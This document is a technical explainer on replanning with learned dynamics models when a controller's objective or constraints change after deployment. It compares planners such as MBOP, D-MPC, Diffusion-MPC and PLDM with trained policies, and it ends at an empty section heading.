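# Changing objectives and adding constraints at test time by replanning

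## Planners, trained policies and what a change of objective asks of each

A controller turns measurements into actions, such as torques for a robot's joints, valve positions in a chemical plant, or steering angles for a car. Its designers express its objective as a cost to keep low or a reward to keep high (one is the negative of the other). Objectives often change after the controller goes into service. For example, an operator may want to use less energy, a robot may have to go somewhere new, or a safety rule may close off part of the workspace. How much work the change causes depends largely on when the controller optimizes.

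In decision-time planning, a controller optimizes while it acts. At each moment it searches over possible futures, predicted by a model of the machine and its surroundings, and takes the action that begins the best one. Other controllers use an amortized policy, a neural network that maps the current state directly to an action. The optimization happens beforehand, when the network is trained, typically by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), so each later use takes little computation. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) makes the same distinction between model predictive control, the standard form of decision-time planning, which solves its problems online and can enforce constraints explicitly, and reinforcement learning, which moves most of the computation offline.

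A planner should be able to take a new objective as an input to its search, whereas a trained policy has the old objective encoded throughout its weights. This distinction is only roughly right, because most recent planners rely on learned components, some of which have also learned the old objective.

### The planning loop

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a fixed number of steps ahead, acts, and plans again. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, give the problem that the controller solves at every step. With H for the number of steps it looks ahead, the horizon, the problem is:

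$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \; + \; V(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = s,\qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\qquad h(x_k,u_k)\ge 0,\qquad h_H(x_H)\ge 0$$

Here s is the machine's current state, the u's are planned actions, and the x's are the states that should follow from them. The function f is the dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The stage cost ℓ is the cost of each step of the plan, and V is the terminal value, an estimate of the value of everything that happens after the horizon. The constraints require h and h_H to stay at or above zero. The constraint on the final state, h_H, keeps a plan from ending in a state with no acceptable continuation.

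In each cycle, the controller measures the state s, solves the problem to get H actions, and applies only the first, or sometimes the first few. It discards the rest, measures the new state, and repeats. The discarded actions still help in choosing the first, because how good it is depends on what can follow it. Replanning also limits the damage from an imperfect model, because each new plan starts from the machine's actual state.

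Reiter and colleagues describe a trade-off between the horizon H and the terminal value V. An accurate V allows a short horizon. With a long horizon, the accuracy of V matters less, and many controllers set V to zero, but longer problems take more time to solve. Sometimes no sequence of actions satisfies all the constraints, and the solver has no solution to return, so practical controllers often penalize violations instead of forbidding them. With an exact penalty and a large enough weight, the solution still satisfies all the constraints whenever that is possible.

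### How sampling planners search

When f is a neural network, many planners solve the problem by guessing and checking. The simplest version, random shooting, draws a batch of action sequences, runs each through the model, adds up the costs and keeps the one with the lowest total. The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeats this, improving its guesses each round. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, describe the steps: draw N candidate sequences from a Gaussian distribution, simulate each in the learned model, total its reward, refit the Gaussian's mean and variance to a fixed number of the best, and draw again. After a few rounds the distribution concentrates around a good plan. At the next time step, the search begins from the old plan shifted by one step.

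Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) keeps all the candidates and averages them, with far more weight on the good ones. If candidate n has total reward R_n and proposes the action u_t^(n) at step t, the planned action is

$$u_t = \frac{\sum_n e^{R_n/\lambda}\, u_t^{(n)}}{\sum_n e^{R_n/\lambda}}$$

where a small λ pushes the average towards the single best candidate.

In both methods, the objective enters the search only through the scores. Liu and colleagues note that the planner typically has no trainable parameters. Replacing the function that computes the scores therefore changes the objective without changing the search procedure.

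### Where the objective sits

In a planner with a hand-written stage cost, the objective is a formula that anyone can read and edit. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a planner for simulated navigation. Its cost is the summed distance between the predicted states and the goal, measured in a representation that an encoder learned from images. They note that switching to another task requires redefining the cost but not retraining the encoder or the forward model.

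Designers often cannot write the objective as an editable formula, because a planner that works from camera images may have no variable for what they care about. Instead, they train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward from the state. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the reward model in *JEPA-TTT* on pairs of observations and task scores before deployment and then froze it. Changing the objective of such a planner requires training a new reward model, and someone has to supply the scores for it.

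When the objective changes, the terminal value is easier to overlook than the stage cost. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) describes a design in which a reinforcement learning agent trains offline and its value function then serves as the terminal cost of an MPC controller, which handles the constraints. The objective is then encoded in both the stage cost and the value function. If an engineer edits only the stage cost, the value function still predicts returns under the old objective.

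The action prior is a learned policy that proposes candidates for the planner to score. In *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to imitate recorded behaviour, so it favours candidates that serve the recorded controllers' goals and only rarely proposes others.

An amortized policy has none of these separable parts at run time. Reiter and colleagues describe it as an explicit function of the state with adjustable parameters, which training changes in response to observed costs. After training, only the cost function's effect on the weights remains, so there is no cost function to edit.

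The dynamics model is supposed to predict how the world behaves regardless of the objective. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) doubt that this holds for current neural world models, whose internal representations they describe as generally tied to the training task. A model that learned to track only what mattered for the old reward may omit a quantity that the new reward depends on.

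### Four kinds of change

The smallest change is to keep the same cost terms and adjust their weights, for example to put more weight on saving energy and less on speed. Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, score a plan for a four-legged robot by a weighted sum of separate rewards. The user sets the weights at deployment, so this kind of change only requires new values for a few numbers.

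A new goal changes what the terms of the objective refer to. Sobal and colleagues flipped the sign of the cost in their goal-reaching planner to make it avoid a pursuer. A goal-conditioned policy, which is a trained policy that takes the desired state as an extra input, can also serve a new goal if training covered that goal or a very similar one. However, it cannot switch to avoiding a state in the same way, because it was trained only to reach the state it is given.

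A new constraint shrinks the set of permitted behaviour. Unlike a higher cost, a violation can't be offset by improvements elsewhere. Huang and colleagues impose tighter joint limits by repeatedly clipping the joint angles in each candidate plan to the narrower range while the planner is still constructing it. An ordinary trained policy has no step where a constraint can be imposed like this, but engineers can add a safety filter after it to replace unsafe actions.

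When a robot's motor weakens or the floor becomes slippery, the dynamics change but the objective doesn't, which is the reverse of what happens when a user asks for something new. Zhou and colleagues simulated a change in dynamics by halving the torque range of one foot joint on a two-legged walker, and its normalized score fell from 76.21 to 22.74. After they collected 100 episodes on the damaged walker and retrained only the dynamics model, the score rose to 30.65, still far below the original. Zhang and colleagues did better with more experience. Across eight changes of dynamics in four simulated environments, they kept updating the predictor over 500 episodes while leaving the reward model frozen, and the average best score rose from 0.267 to 0.678.

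### A walking robot told to keep its torso low

Suppose a legged robot has learned to walk at normal height and now has to pass under a row of pipes, keeping its torso below a height z_max. The planner can impose this limit as a constraint, z_max − z(x_k) ≥ 0 at every step k of the plan, where z(x_k) is the predicted torso height. It can instead add a penalty such as w·max(0, z(x_k) − z_max)² to the objective, where the weight w sets how heavily exceeding the limit is penalized.

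| Design | Where the objective sits | What the torso limit requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a written cost, torso height in the state | Stage cost | One added constraint or penalty term |
| Planner with a reward model | Network fitted to the old scores | A predictor of height, and labelled data to train it |
| Planner with a learned terminal value | Stage cost and value function | The added term, and a value function that no longer favours walking tall |
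| Planner with an action prior | Stage cost and proposed actions | The added term, and a wider search if the prior seldom crouches |
| Amortized policy | Policy weights | More training, unless height was already one of its inputs |

Two experiments come close to this case. Zhou and colleagues used the simulated walker, whose state includes its torso height. They kept the dynamics model and the action prior and replaced the learned objective with a formula that rewards closeness to a target height. The walker started at a height of 1.25. With a target of 1.2 it balanced in place, and with a target of 1.4 it jumped repeatedly. With a target of 0.9 it lowered its torso but then leaned too far forward, which ended the episode early.

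In that last result, the formula replaced a learned objective that had predicted future reward well beyond the plan's 32 steps and had been trained with a penalty of 100 for falling over. Setting the learned objective's weight to zero removed both the longer-range prediction and the influence of that penalty. The planner did optimize the new score, but that score covered only 32 steps of torso height and had no term for staying upright. A weight above zero on the old objective might have kept the walker on its feet for longer, though it would also have brought back some of the old preference for walking normally.

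Huang and colleagues made the change on a real four-legged robot, which lowered its body from 25 cm to 18 cm. They could not write the height reward as a formula, because the robot observes only its joint angles, joint speeds, rate of turning and the direction of gravity, not its body height. So they trained a reward model for height and had the planner use that. The training data already contained walking at both heights but no transitions between them, so planning supplied only the transition. They give the target in the height reward as 15 cm, which is 3 cm lower than the robot went. A reward favours a height but does not guarantee it, so a robot that must fit under a pipe needs a height constraint.

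### How to judge the gain

Because replanning avoids retraining, the most informative comparison is with a policy retrained for the new objective, measured by return, the total reward collected under that objective. This comparison is often missing. The walker experiment is a qualitative demonstration, in which Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference from another planner. Huang and colleagues report that planning cut an energy penalty in simulation from 0.774 to 0.482, compared with a policy that does no planning for the new objective. Such a policy is fairly easy to beat because it was never given that objective.

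A retrained policy might well perform better than a planner on the new objective. On Sobal and colleagues' original goal-reaching task, with plentiful, good data, the planner succeeded in 79.6% of episodes and the trained policies in 86% to 100%. If a similar gap held for the new objective, replanning would avoid retraining but perform somewhat worse. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the objective changes.

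Changing an objective by editing a formula takes as long as typing and testing the new one, whereas each training run by Zhou and colleagues took about two days on one A100 graphics processor. However, the time counted should include everything the change required, including any new reward model and the collection of data for it. By that measure, lowering the real robot's body height took more than editing time, even though the planner's main model stayed the same.

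A planner saves training but needs more computation for each action. On the simulated walker, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.35 milliseconds per step for a simple policy network, 4.8 for an earlier planner with small networks, and 94 for their own planner. In the navigation study, a 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with planning and 0.12 seconds with a trained policy, or roughly 67 and 0.6 milliseconds per step.

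A robot that issues commands 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each. Huang and colleagues cut their planner's delay from 198 milliseconds to 21, partly by reusing work from the previous plan and partly by computing each new plan while the robot carried out the old one. But planning during execution means that each action is based on a measurement at least three control cycles old.

Training a policy network to copy the planner's actions can also recover all of the lost speed. Zhou and colleagues did this with a small network, which scored 65.08 on average against the planner's 65.98 and ran as fast as any other policy of its size. But the network is again an amortized policy, with the current objective in its weights, so the next change of objective requires going back to the planner.

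## Swapping the cost function in a planner that uses a learned model

Giving a planner a new cost function is quick, but the engineer also has to choose weights and decide what to do with the planner's other learned parts. Both choices affect how well the planner performs on the new objective.

### The procedure

For example, a cart on a rail might have to swing a hanging pole upright and hold it there. The planner uses a learned model of the cart and pole, and the operator now wants the cart to stay on the left half of the rail.

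1. Write the new cost in terms of the predicted states. If x is the cart's position, measured from the middle of the rail and increasing to the right, a reward of −max(0, x)² per step is zero on the left half and gets worse the further the cart strays to the right.
2. Choose the weight of the new cost relative to the old one. Setting the old weight to zero replaces the old objective completely. That suits a new goal but not a limit, because a cart that only has to stay on the left can do so without ever lifting the pole.
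3. Decide whether to keep the terminal value and the action prior. Keeping them biases the planner towards the old behaviour. Without them, the planner looks only H steps ahead and has to find good actions with less help.
4. Replan at every step as before, using the new score.
5. Compare the cost that the planner predicted with the cost that the machine then incurs. If the real cost is much higher, the model is probably inaccurate in the states that the new objective leads to. If the two agree but the behaviour is still bad, the new cost is probably missing a term, as seems to have happened with the simulated walker that fell over while crouching.

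### Model-Based Offline Planning

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2021) presents MBOP, an early planner of this kind that learns entirely from logs. The logs are recordings of other controllers running in simulation. MBOP has three learned parts. One predicts the next state and reward, another copies the recorded controller's actions and serves as the action prior, and the third estimates the return over a fixed number of further steps and serves as the terminal value. Each part is an ensemble, usually of three networks that started from different random weights.

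At every control step, MBOP builds a batch of candidate plans, 100 or 1,000 in most of the experiments. For each step of a candidate, the prior proposes an action, the planner adds random noise and mixes in the corresponding action from its previous plan, and the model predicts what happens next. The score R_n of candidate n is its total predicted reward plus its terminal value. MBOP then averages the candidates as MPPI does, weighting each by exp(κR_n), where κ corresponds to 1/λ in the MPPI formula.

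To add an objective, the user supplies a function f_obj that scores a single state. Adding up its values along candidate n gives a second score, R'_n, and the update becomes

$$u_t = \frac{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n + \kappa_{\text{obj}} R'_n}\, u_t^{(n)}}{\sum_n e^{\kappa R_n + \kappa_{\text{obj}} R'_n}}$$

Suppose the planner has two candidates. Plan A keeps the cart on the left, with R = 10 and R' = 0, and plan B crosses the middle, with R = 12 and R' = −1. Plan B's weight relative to plan A's is exp(2κ − κ_obj). With κ = 1 and κ_obj = 0, plan B gets about 7.4 times plan A's weight, or 88% of the weight in the average. Raising κ_obj to 5 reduces plan B's share to about 5%.

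The ratio κ_obj/κ is therefore an exchange rate between the two objectives, and here any ratio above 2 favours plan A. Raising both weights by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged but moves the average closer to the single best candidate. Plan B keeps some influence however large the weights are, and the average will cross the middle if every candidate does, so a penalty of this kind can make violations rare but can't rule them out.

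Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tried three changes of objective. In the cart task, they kept the original reward and added a penalty for leaving one half of the rail. The planner kept the cart in that half with a return above 750. Without the penalty, its average return was between 792 and 846, depending on how much data it had learned from, so the penalty lowered the return by a fairly small amount.

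The next test used a four-legged robot whose original task was to walk forwards. The test set κ to zero and rewarded velocity in a chosen direction: forwards, backwards, left or right. The planner steered the robot towards each heading but kept a bias towards walking forwards. The paper attributes this bias to the action prior and the value function. With κ at zero, however, the update no longer uses R_n, which includes the terminal value. If the experiment used the formula as written, the bias most likely came from the prior, which still proposed all the candidates.

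They also penalized a two-legged walker for raising its torso above a height of 1.1. The walker stayed below that height nearly 80% of the time and earned a return of 730. Without the penalty, the planner's best average return was 909, with the largest dataset. If the height test used the same data, the penalty reduced the return by about a fifth.

### What the planner loses without its old parts

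An engineer who worries about bias can remove the prior, the terminal value or both. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold measured how this affects performance on the original tasks, tuning the horizon and other settings separately for each version. To remove the prior, they replaced it with random Gaussian actions.

| Task and number of recorded steps | Full planner | No action prior | No terminal value | Neither |
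|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 5,000 | 803 | 606 | 715 | 727 |
| Cart and pole, 500,000 | 846 | 841 | 823 | 782 |
| Four-legged robot, 5,000 | 974 | 562 | 960 | 570 |
| Four-legged robot, 500,000 | 995 | 994 | 984 | 965 |
| Two-legged walker, 50,000 | 775 | 87 | 723 | 59 |
| Two-legged walker, 5,000,000 | 909 | 784 | 834 | 620 |

The prior is nearly indispensable for the walker when data is scarce, but the four-legged robot does almost as well without it when given 500,000 recorded steps. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold suggest dropping the prior for new goals and constraints when data is plentiful. The table probably overstates what an engineer would lose by dropping the old parts after a change of objective, because it measures their value on the task they were trained for.

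Planning with MBOP is slower than using its cloned prior alone as a policy, though the slowdown is small compared with that of later planners. On the walker, MBOP could choose 40 to 106 actions a second, compared with 362 for the prior alone. The rate of 106 is for a horizon of 4 steps. For the rate of 40, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold give a horizon of 40 steps in their main text and 16 in an appendix. For machines that need faster control, they suggest training a policy for the specific task.

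Argenson and Dulac-Arnold did not retrain a policy for any of the new objectives, although Yu and colleagues had already done this for an altered reward with MOPO, a 2020 method that trains a policy inside a learned model. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold compared MBOP with MOPO only on the original tasks, where the result depended on the data. On a simulated hopping robot, MBOP scored 48.8 and MOPO 26.5 with recordings of a single mid-level policy, but MBOP scored 12.4 and MOPO 92.5 with mixed recordings.

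### Searching more widely and pruning the results

The action prior can limit the planner even when the objective stays the same. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that MBOP searches too narrowly because it adds only a little noise to the prior's actions. Its candidates all resemble the recorded behaviour, so it can miss good actions whose outcomes the model could have predicted well enough. They had industrial control in mind, where operators occasionally change the reward after altering a system's settings or replacing a device.

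Their planner, MOPP, also starts from a copy of the recorded behaviour, but it spreads its samples more widely. At each step it draws several actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value, a learned estimate of the return that follows a given action. A wider search is more likely to lead into states that the logs never covered, where the model can predict a high reward by mistake. MOPP detects this by comparing the predictions of its ensemble of models:

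$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j} \left\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \right\|^2$$

MOPP discards a candidate if the models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold at any step. If fewer than 20% of the candidates remain, it restores the least uncertain discarded ones until it reaches 20%, so the planner always has candidates to average.

Zhan and colleagues report that MOPP consistently outperforms MBOP. The pruning rule also does not depend on how much reward a plan collects, so it applies to a new objective without modification. The Q-values do depend on the reward, so an engineer who changed the objective but kept the old Q-values would still steer every candidate towards actions that earned high reward under the old objective.

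### Ranking complete plans

A diffusion model learns from examples to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps. In Diffusion Model Predictive Control (D-MPC), one diffusion model proposes whole sequences of actions, and another predicts the states that would follow. Zhou and colleagues had the planner draw 64 sequences of 32 actions each, score them all and execute the first action of the best one.

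Picking one plan avoids a weakness of averaging. If half of the good candidates pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average can run into it. D-MPC also did much better than MBOP on the original rewards, with an average score of 65.98 against 33.13 over six locomotion datasets. Most of the improvement came from changing how the planner proposes and selects actions. The average score was already 52.93 with a diffusion prior that proposes one action at a time, ranking instead of averaging, and an ordinary one-step dynamics model.

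To introduce a new reward, Zhou and colleagues replace the score of each candidate with

$$V_n = \kappa J_n + \tilde{\kappa} \tilde{J}_n$$

where J_n is the learned estimate of future reward under the old objective and J̃_n is the new reward averaged over the 32 steps. The two terms are on very different scales. J_n adds up all future rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, so a constant reward of 1 per step makes it up to 100, while the same reward makes J̃_n equal to 1. With equal weights, the old objective could easily drown out the new one. What counts is how much each term varies between candidates, so an engineer should look at that spread before setting the weights.

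In the torso-height experiment, Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by setting κ to zero. Their new reward for a torso height h was

$$5\exp\left(-\frac{(h-h_{\text{target}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = 0.0005$$

This peak is very narrow, with σ about 2.2 cm. At the walker's starting height of 1.25 m, the reward is about 0.4 for a target of 1.2 m, less than a billionth for a target of 1.4 m, and smaller still for 0.9 m. D-MPC can work with such tiny values because it only picks the highest-scoring candidate. A planner that weights candidates by exp(κR) would weight them almost equally until some came within a few centimetres of the target. It would need a reward that changes over a wider range of heights, such as the negative squared distance from the target.

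Zhou and colleagues show only one episode for each target. Two of the three episodes ended in a fall, including the jumping one, where the walker fell after its third jump. The new reward clearly changed what the walker did, but the experiment doesn't measure how well or how reliably it did so.

The fast network trained to copy the planner doesn't help answer that either, because it copied plans made for the original rewards.

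### Steering a plan while generating it

Diffuser, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022, brings in the new reward earlier. It generates states and actions together with a single diffusion model, which therefore acts as both the dynamics model and the action prior. After each step of noise removal, it shifts the unfinished trajectory τ in the direction that increases the reward:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta_k \Sigma_k \nabla_\tau R(\tau)$$

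Here ∇R is the gradient of the reward, Σ_k is the variance of the noise at step k, and η_k sets the strength of the push. This method, called guidance, requires a reward with a usable gradient, whereas ranking works with any reward that a computer can evaluate. But guidance can produce plans that the model would rarely generate by chance.

Diffuser did about as well as D-MPC on the height rewards, though Zhou and colleagues published no scores for the comparison. On the walker with the weakened foot joint, fine-tuning helped D-MPC slightly but lowered Diffuser's score from 25.85 to 6.8. Diffuser has no separate dynamics model, so the researchers had to fine-tune the whole network on recordings of poor walking.

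Huang and colleagues combined guidance with ranking in Diffusion-MPC, their planner for a four-legged robot. It aims to draw trajectories from the distribution

$$\pi(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\lambda R(\tau)}\, \mathbf{1}\{\tau \in C\}$$

where p is the learned model's distribution, λ is the strength of the reward, and the last factor is 1 for trajectories that satisfy the constraints C and 0 for all others. The exponential plays the same role as in MBOP's weights. In both planners, the reward can only make a behaviour more likely relative to what the learned distribution already contains. If p gives a behaviour a probability of zero, no reward will produce it.

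They measured the contributions of guidance and ranking separately in 1,000 simulated environments. The numbers are penalties, so lower is better, and each row has its own scale.

| New objective | One candidate, no guidance | Best of 100, no guidance | One candidate with guidance | Best of 100 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use less energy | 0.825 | 0.626 | 0.519 | 0.482 |
| Keep the body level | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
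| Move the joints more slowly | 0.973 | 0.743 | 0.762 | 0.684 |
| Reduce joint acceleration | 0.349 | 0.254 | 0.267 | 0.249 |

For energy and balance, guiding a single candidate worked better than choosing the best of 100 unguided ones. For the two joint objectives, choosing the best of 100 worked slightly better. Combining the two methods gave the lowest penalty in every row, but for three of the four objectives it improved little on the better method alone.

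A robot can reduce all of these penalties by walking more slowly or standing still. Huang and colleagues ruled this out by requiring the robot to follow its speed and turning commands nearly as well as the baseline did. Any test of a new cost needs a check like this, because the easiest way for a planner to reduce the new cost is often to perform worse on the original task.

Clipping the plan sometimes worked better than guiding it with a reward. When they clipped the planned joint speeds to a limit, a single unguided candidate had a penalty of 0.553, lower than the 0.684 they got by combining guidance with 100 candidates. Clipping is only possible when the limited quantity is part of the plan. Energy use is not part of the plan, so they trained a reward network to predict it, as they did for body height.

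On the real robot, planning for low energy use reduced battery consumption by 20% at a commanded speed of 0.6 m/s, partly because the robot lifted its feet less. Huang and colleagues also hit the robot with a 3.8 kg pendulum. Planning with an added balance reward and constraints raised its success rate in the hardest condition from 0.6 to 0.9. In both tests, the baseline was the same robot without planning for the new objective.

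Changing the objective didn't require retraining this model, but the model needed a good deal of training before it could walk well enough to be used for planning. With training on recorded demonstrations alone, the real robot completed a 10-metre course in 20% of attempts at 0.5 m/s and in none at 1.0 m/s. After further training in simulation, it completed the course every time at both speeds.

### Turning a goal into something to avoid

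The planners described so far use a learned prior, and MBOP and D-MPC also use a learned value. Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model (PLDM), the navigation planner by Sobal and colleagues, uses neither, so editing its distance formula changes the whole objective.

PLDM was compared on 23 datasets with five trained policies: four goal-conditioned policies and HILP. HILP learns a representation in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, then trains a policy to move in any chosen direction through that representation. To reach a goal, the policy is given the direction towards it.

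The main test environment has two rooms joined by a door. Each method must move a dot to a random point in the other room within 200 steps, and receives only a 64 × 64 pixel image as input. With 3 million recorded steps of good data, PLDM had the lowest success rate, at 79.6%, and HILP had the highest, at 100%. Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from skilful recordings because it learns only how the environment changes, not how to act in it.

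Worse data hurt the goal-conditioned policies more than the planner:

- With recordings of only 16 steps each, the goal-conditioned policies failed, since the longest routes take about 90 steps and they had never trained on such distant goals. PLDM and HILP could combine what they had learned from separate recordings.
- When no recording passed through the door, PLDM's success rate fell to 34.4% and the goal-conditioned policies' to between 8.4% and 26.3%. HILP stayed at 100%.
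- With only a few thousand recorded steps, PLDM still succeeded in almost half of the episodes and did better than all the policies, including HILP.

They then changed the task without further training. Another dot chased the controlled dot along the shortest path, and the controlled dot had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They flipped the sign of the cost for PLDM and reversed the direction given to the policy for HILP. They left out the goal-conditioned policies, which can only approach a state.

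PLDM evaded the chaser more successfully than HILP and kept farther away from it, even though HILP had been perfect at the original task. PLDM's cost function was fairly crude, since it measured distance from the chaser's current position, as if the chaser would stand still for the whole plan. Replanning after every step partly corrects for this.

It is hard to tell how much of PLDM's advantage came from planning, because the two methods also use different representations, and reversing a direction in HILP's representation may be a poor way to express avoidance. HILP was not trained to avoid anything, so the result does not show that PLDM would beat a policy trained to evade.

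PLDM's advantage was clearest when the surroundings changed. Sobal and colleagues trained all the methods on recordings of random movement in 5 to 40 small mazes and tested them in mazes with new layouts. Only PLDM succeeded reliably, and it did so even with just five training mazes. Every method succeeded at least 97% of the time on a single fixed layout, so the policies' trouble with new layouts wasn't simply an inability to navigate mazes.

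Planning causes a roughly hundredfold slowdown. Sobal and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple navigation tasks and that their findings may not carry over to physical robots.

### Comparing with a policy retrained for the new objective

None of the MBOP, D-MPC, Diffusion-MPC and PLDM studies trained a policy on the new objective, so they can't show how much performance an engineer loses by replanning instead.

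Scores on the original rewards suggest roughly how the planner would compare with a retrained policy. On the six locomotion datasets where D-MPC averaged 65.98, two common methods for training a policy from recordings, CQL and IQL, averaged 65.45 and 67.47. The planner did about as well as the policies when its prior and value function suited the reward. If the reward changed, a retrained policy would learn from the new one, while the planner would have an outdated value function or none. So with plentiful data, the planner seems more likely to score below the retrained policy than above it. With scarce data or an unfamiliar layout, it could still score higher, because retraining on the same recordings would not fill the gaps in them.

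A fair test would give the same recordings and the same new reward to four controllers:

- the old policy, unchanged
- the planner with only its cost changed
- the planner with its prior and value function retrained as well
- a policy retrained from scratch

The difference in performance between the two planners would measure how much the outdated parts hurt. The difference between the fully retrained planner and the retrained policy would show what planning contributes. If the new reward is a formula over the recorded states, the policy can be retrained on the existing recordings with the new reward computed for them, so the test would need more computation but no new data.

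## Checking that the learned model can support the new objective

A new objective is only useful if the dynamics model can predict the quantities it depends on, in the states the new plans lead to. A model that worked well for the old objective can fail at this even though the physics hasn't changed. Its training data may not cover those states, its internal state may leave out one of those quantities, or the search may select plans that score well only because the model predicts their outcomes wrongly.

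### States missing from the data

In classical system identification, engineers drive a machine through its whole range and fit a model to the measurements. But a reinforcement learning agent gathers most of its data while pursuing one goal, so the data clusters along the routes to that goal. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained a model of the cart and pole on such data and tested it on a grid of states covering the whole range. The model's error on the grid grew rapidly during training.

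*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. In tests on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the data, the less accurately the model predicted that policy's rewards.

How much this matters depends on the new objective. A cart that has to stay on the left half of the rail mostly visits states that the old controller also visited, while one that has to swing the pole up twice as fast probably visits many states that the old controller did not.

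### Variables the model has dropped

A model can also be accurate in familiar states and still lack the variable that the new cost needs. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this happens. Many planners rely on the Bellman update, which adds the reward for one step to the value of the state that the step leads to:

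$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right]$$

Here π is a policy, a is the action it takes in state s, s' is the next state, v is a value function and γ is the discount factor. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every pair of a policy and a value function from those sets.

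For example, a delivery robot's state might consist of its position and battery charge. If the reward depends only on position, and the charge doesn't affect how the robot moves, the value functions can depend only on position too. A model that predicts position correctly and charge at random is then value equivalent to a perfect model. But if the operator adds a penalty for running the battery low, the model can't predict when the robot will incur it.

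Value equivalence can leave much of a model undetermined. With 10 states and 2 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 180 free numbers. Under Grimm and colleagues' bound, matching the true environment on two independent policies and three independent value functions can leave up to 140 of them free. Adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only a perfect model remains.

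Changing the weights on terms the model was already trained on is less of a problem. Grimm and colleagues prove that models that give the same results for several value functions also give the same results for every weighted sum of them. Training a model on separate value functions for speed and energy therefore prepares it for other weightings of the two, at least under the same policies. This isn't guaranteed if the model is trained only on their total.

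Designers accept this narrowness because it helps on the original task. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, small models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than small models trained to predict every transition. MuZero follows roughly the same principle. Its model is trained to predict rewards, values and actions but not observations, so it has no explicit torso height that an engineer could use in a new objective.

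*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker et al., 2021) tested MuZero on unseen reward functions by training it on 45 simulated robot-arm tasks and testing it on others. The paper also tried extra losses that trained the model to predict future observations or their representations. Planning and the extra losses both improved performance on new video game levels, but they helped less on the new arm tasks.

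### Plans that score well by mistake

Lambert and colleagues use the term objective mismatch for training a model to predict accurately when the controller needs it to produce high reward. They trained 1,000 models of the cart and pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when the researchers measured accuracy on expert trajectories, though with many exceptions. When they measured it across the whole state space, they found no clear trend.

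The researchers then searched for a harmful change to one cart-and-pole model, adjusting only its last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters. The change they found cut the reward from 176 to 98, even though the model's accuracy on the validation data rose slightly. A good validation score therefore doesn't rule out an error that ruins the plans.

Such errors do more harm when the planner searches over many plans, because it keeps whichever plan scores highest. Suppose 100 plans are equally good and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score will be too high by about 2.5 on average, or about 3.2 with 1,000 plans.

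Lambert and colleagues reduced the mismatch by weighting training data near the best trajectory more heavily. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. It also concentrates the model's accuracy on one task, which probably makes the model less suitable for a new one.

### Three checks

The first check needs only recordings, and the last needs the real machine or a good simulator.

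1. Test whether the variable can be read from the latent state, the vector in which the model represents its surroundings. Fit a linear regression, called a probe, from latent states to measured values of the variable, and test it on recordings that the fit did not use. If torso height has a standard deviation of 10 cm, an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of 2.2 cm, and an R² of 0.49 leaves 7.1 cm. Repeat the test on latent states predicted several steps ahead, because the predictor can lose a variable that the encoder kept.
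2. Measure the rollout error on trajectories that do well under the new objective. Score the recordings with the new cost, feed the actions from the best stretches to the model, and compare predicted with recorded states at each step up to H. If no recording scores nearly as well as the planner's own plans, those plans probably lie outside the data, and the comparison needs a simulator or short supervised runs.
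3. Compare predicted and achieved return over the first runs, as after any change of cost, but execute some plans to the end of the horizon without replanning, so that both numbers refer to the same actions. Then repeat the comparison with a larger search.

| Problem | Probe | Rollout error | First runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Good on the recordings | Low on old trajectories, high on new ones | Return falls short once the machine enters unfamiliar states |
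| Lost variable | Poor | Can look low in latent space | The planner ignores the quantity, and its score barely changes with it |
| Exploited errors | Often good | Low on typical plans, high on the top-scoring ones | Return falls short, and a larger search can widen the gap |

In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) used probes to explain a planning failure in a task where a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. When they coloured the block red, the planner's success rate fell from 64% to 11.3%. The probe could still recover the block's position, but its R² for the block's angle had dropped from 0.95 to 0.49. The agent kept moving but largely ignored the angle. The colour change caused this failure, but a new objective that depended on the angle would run into the same problem.

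### Stalled plans and wrong rankings

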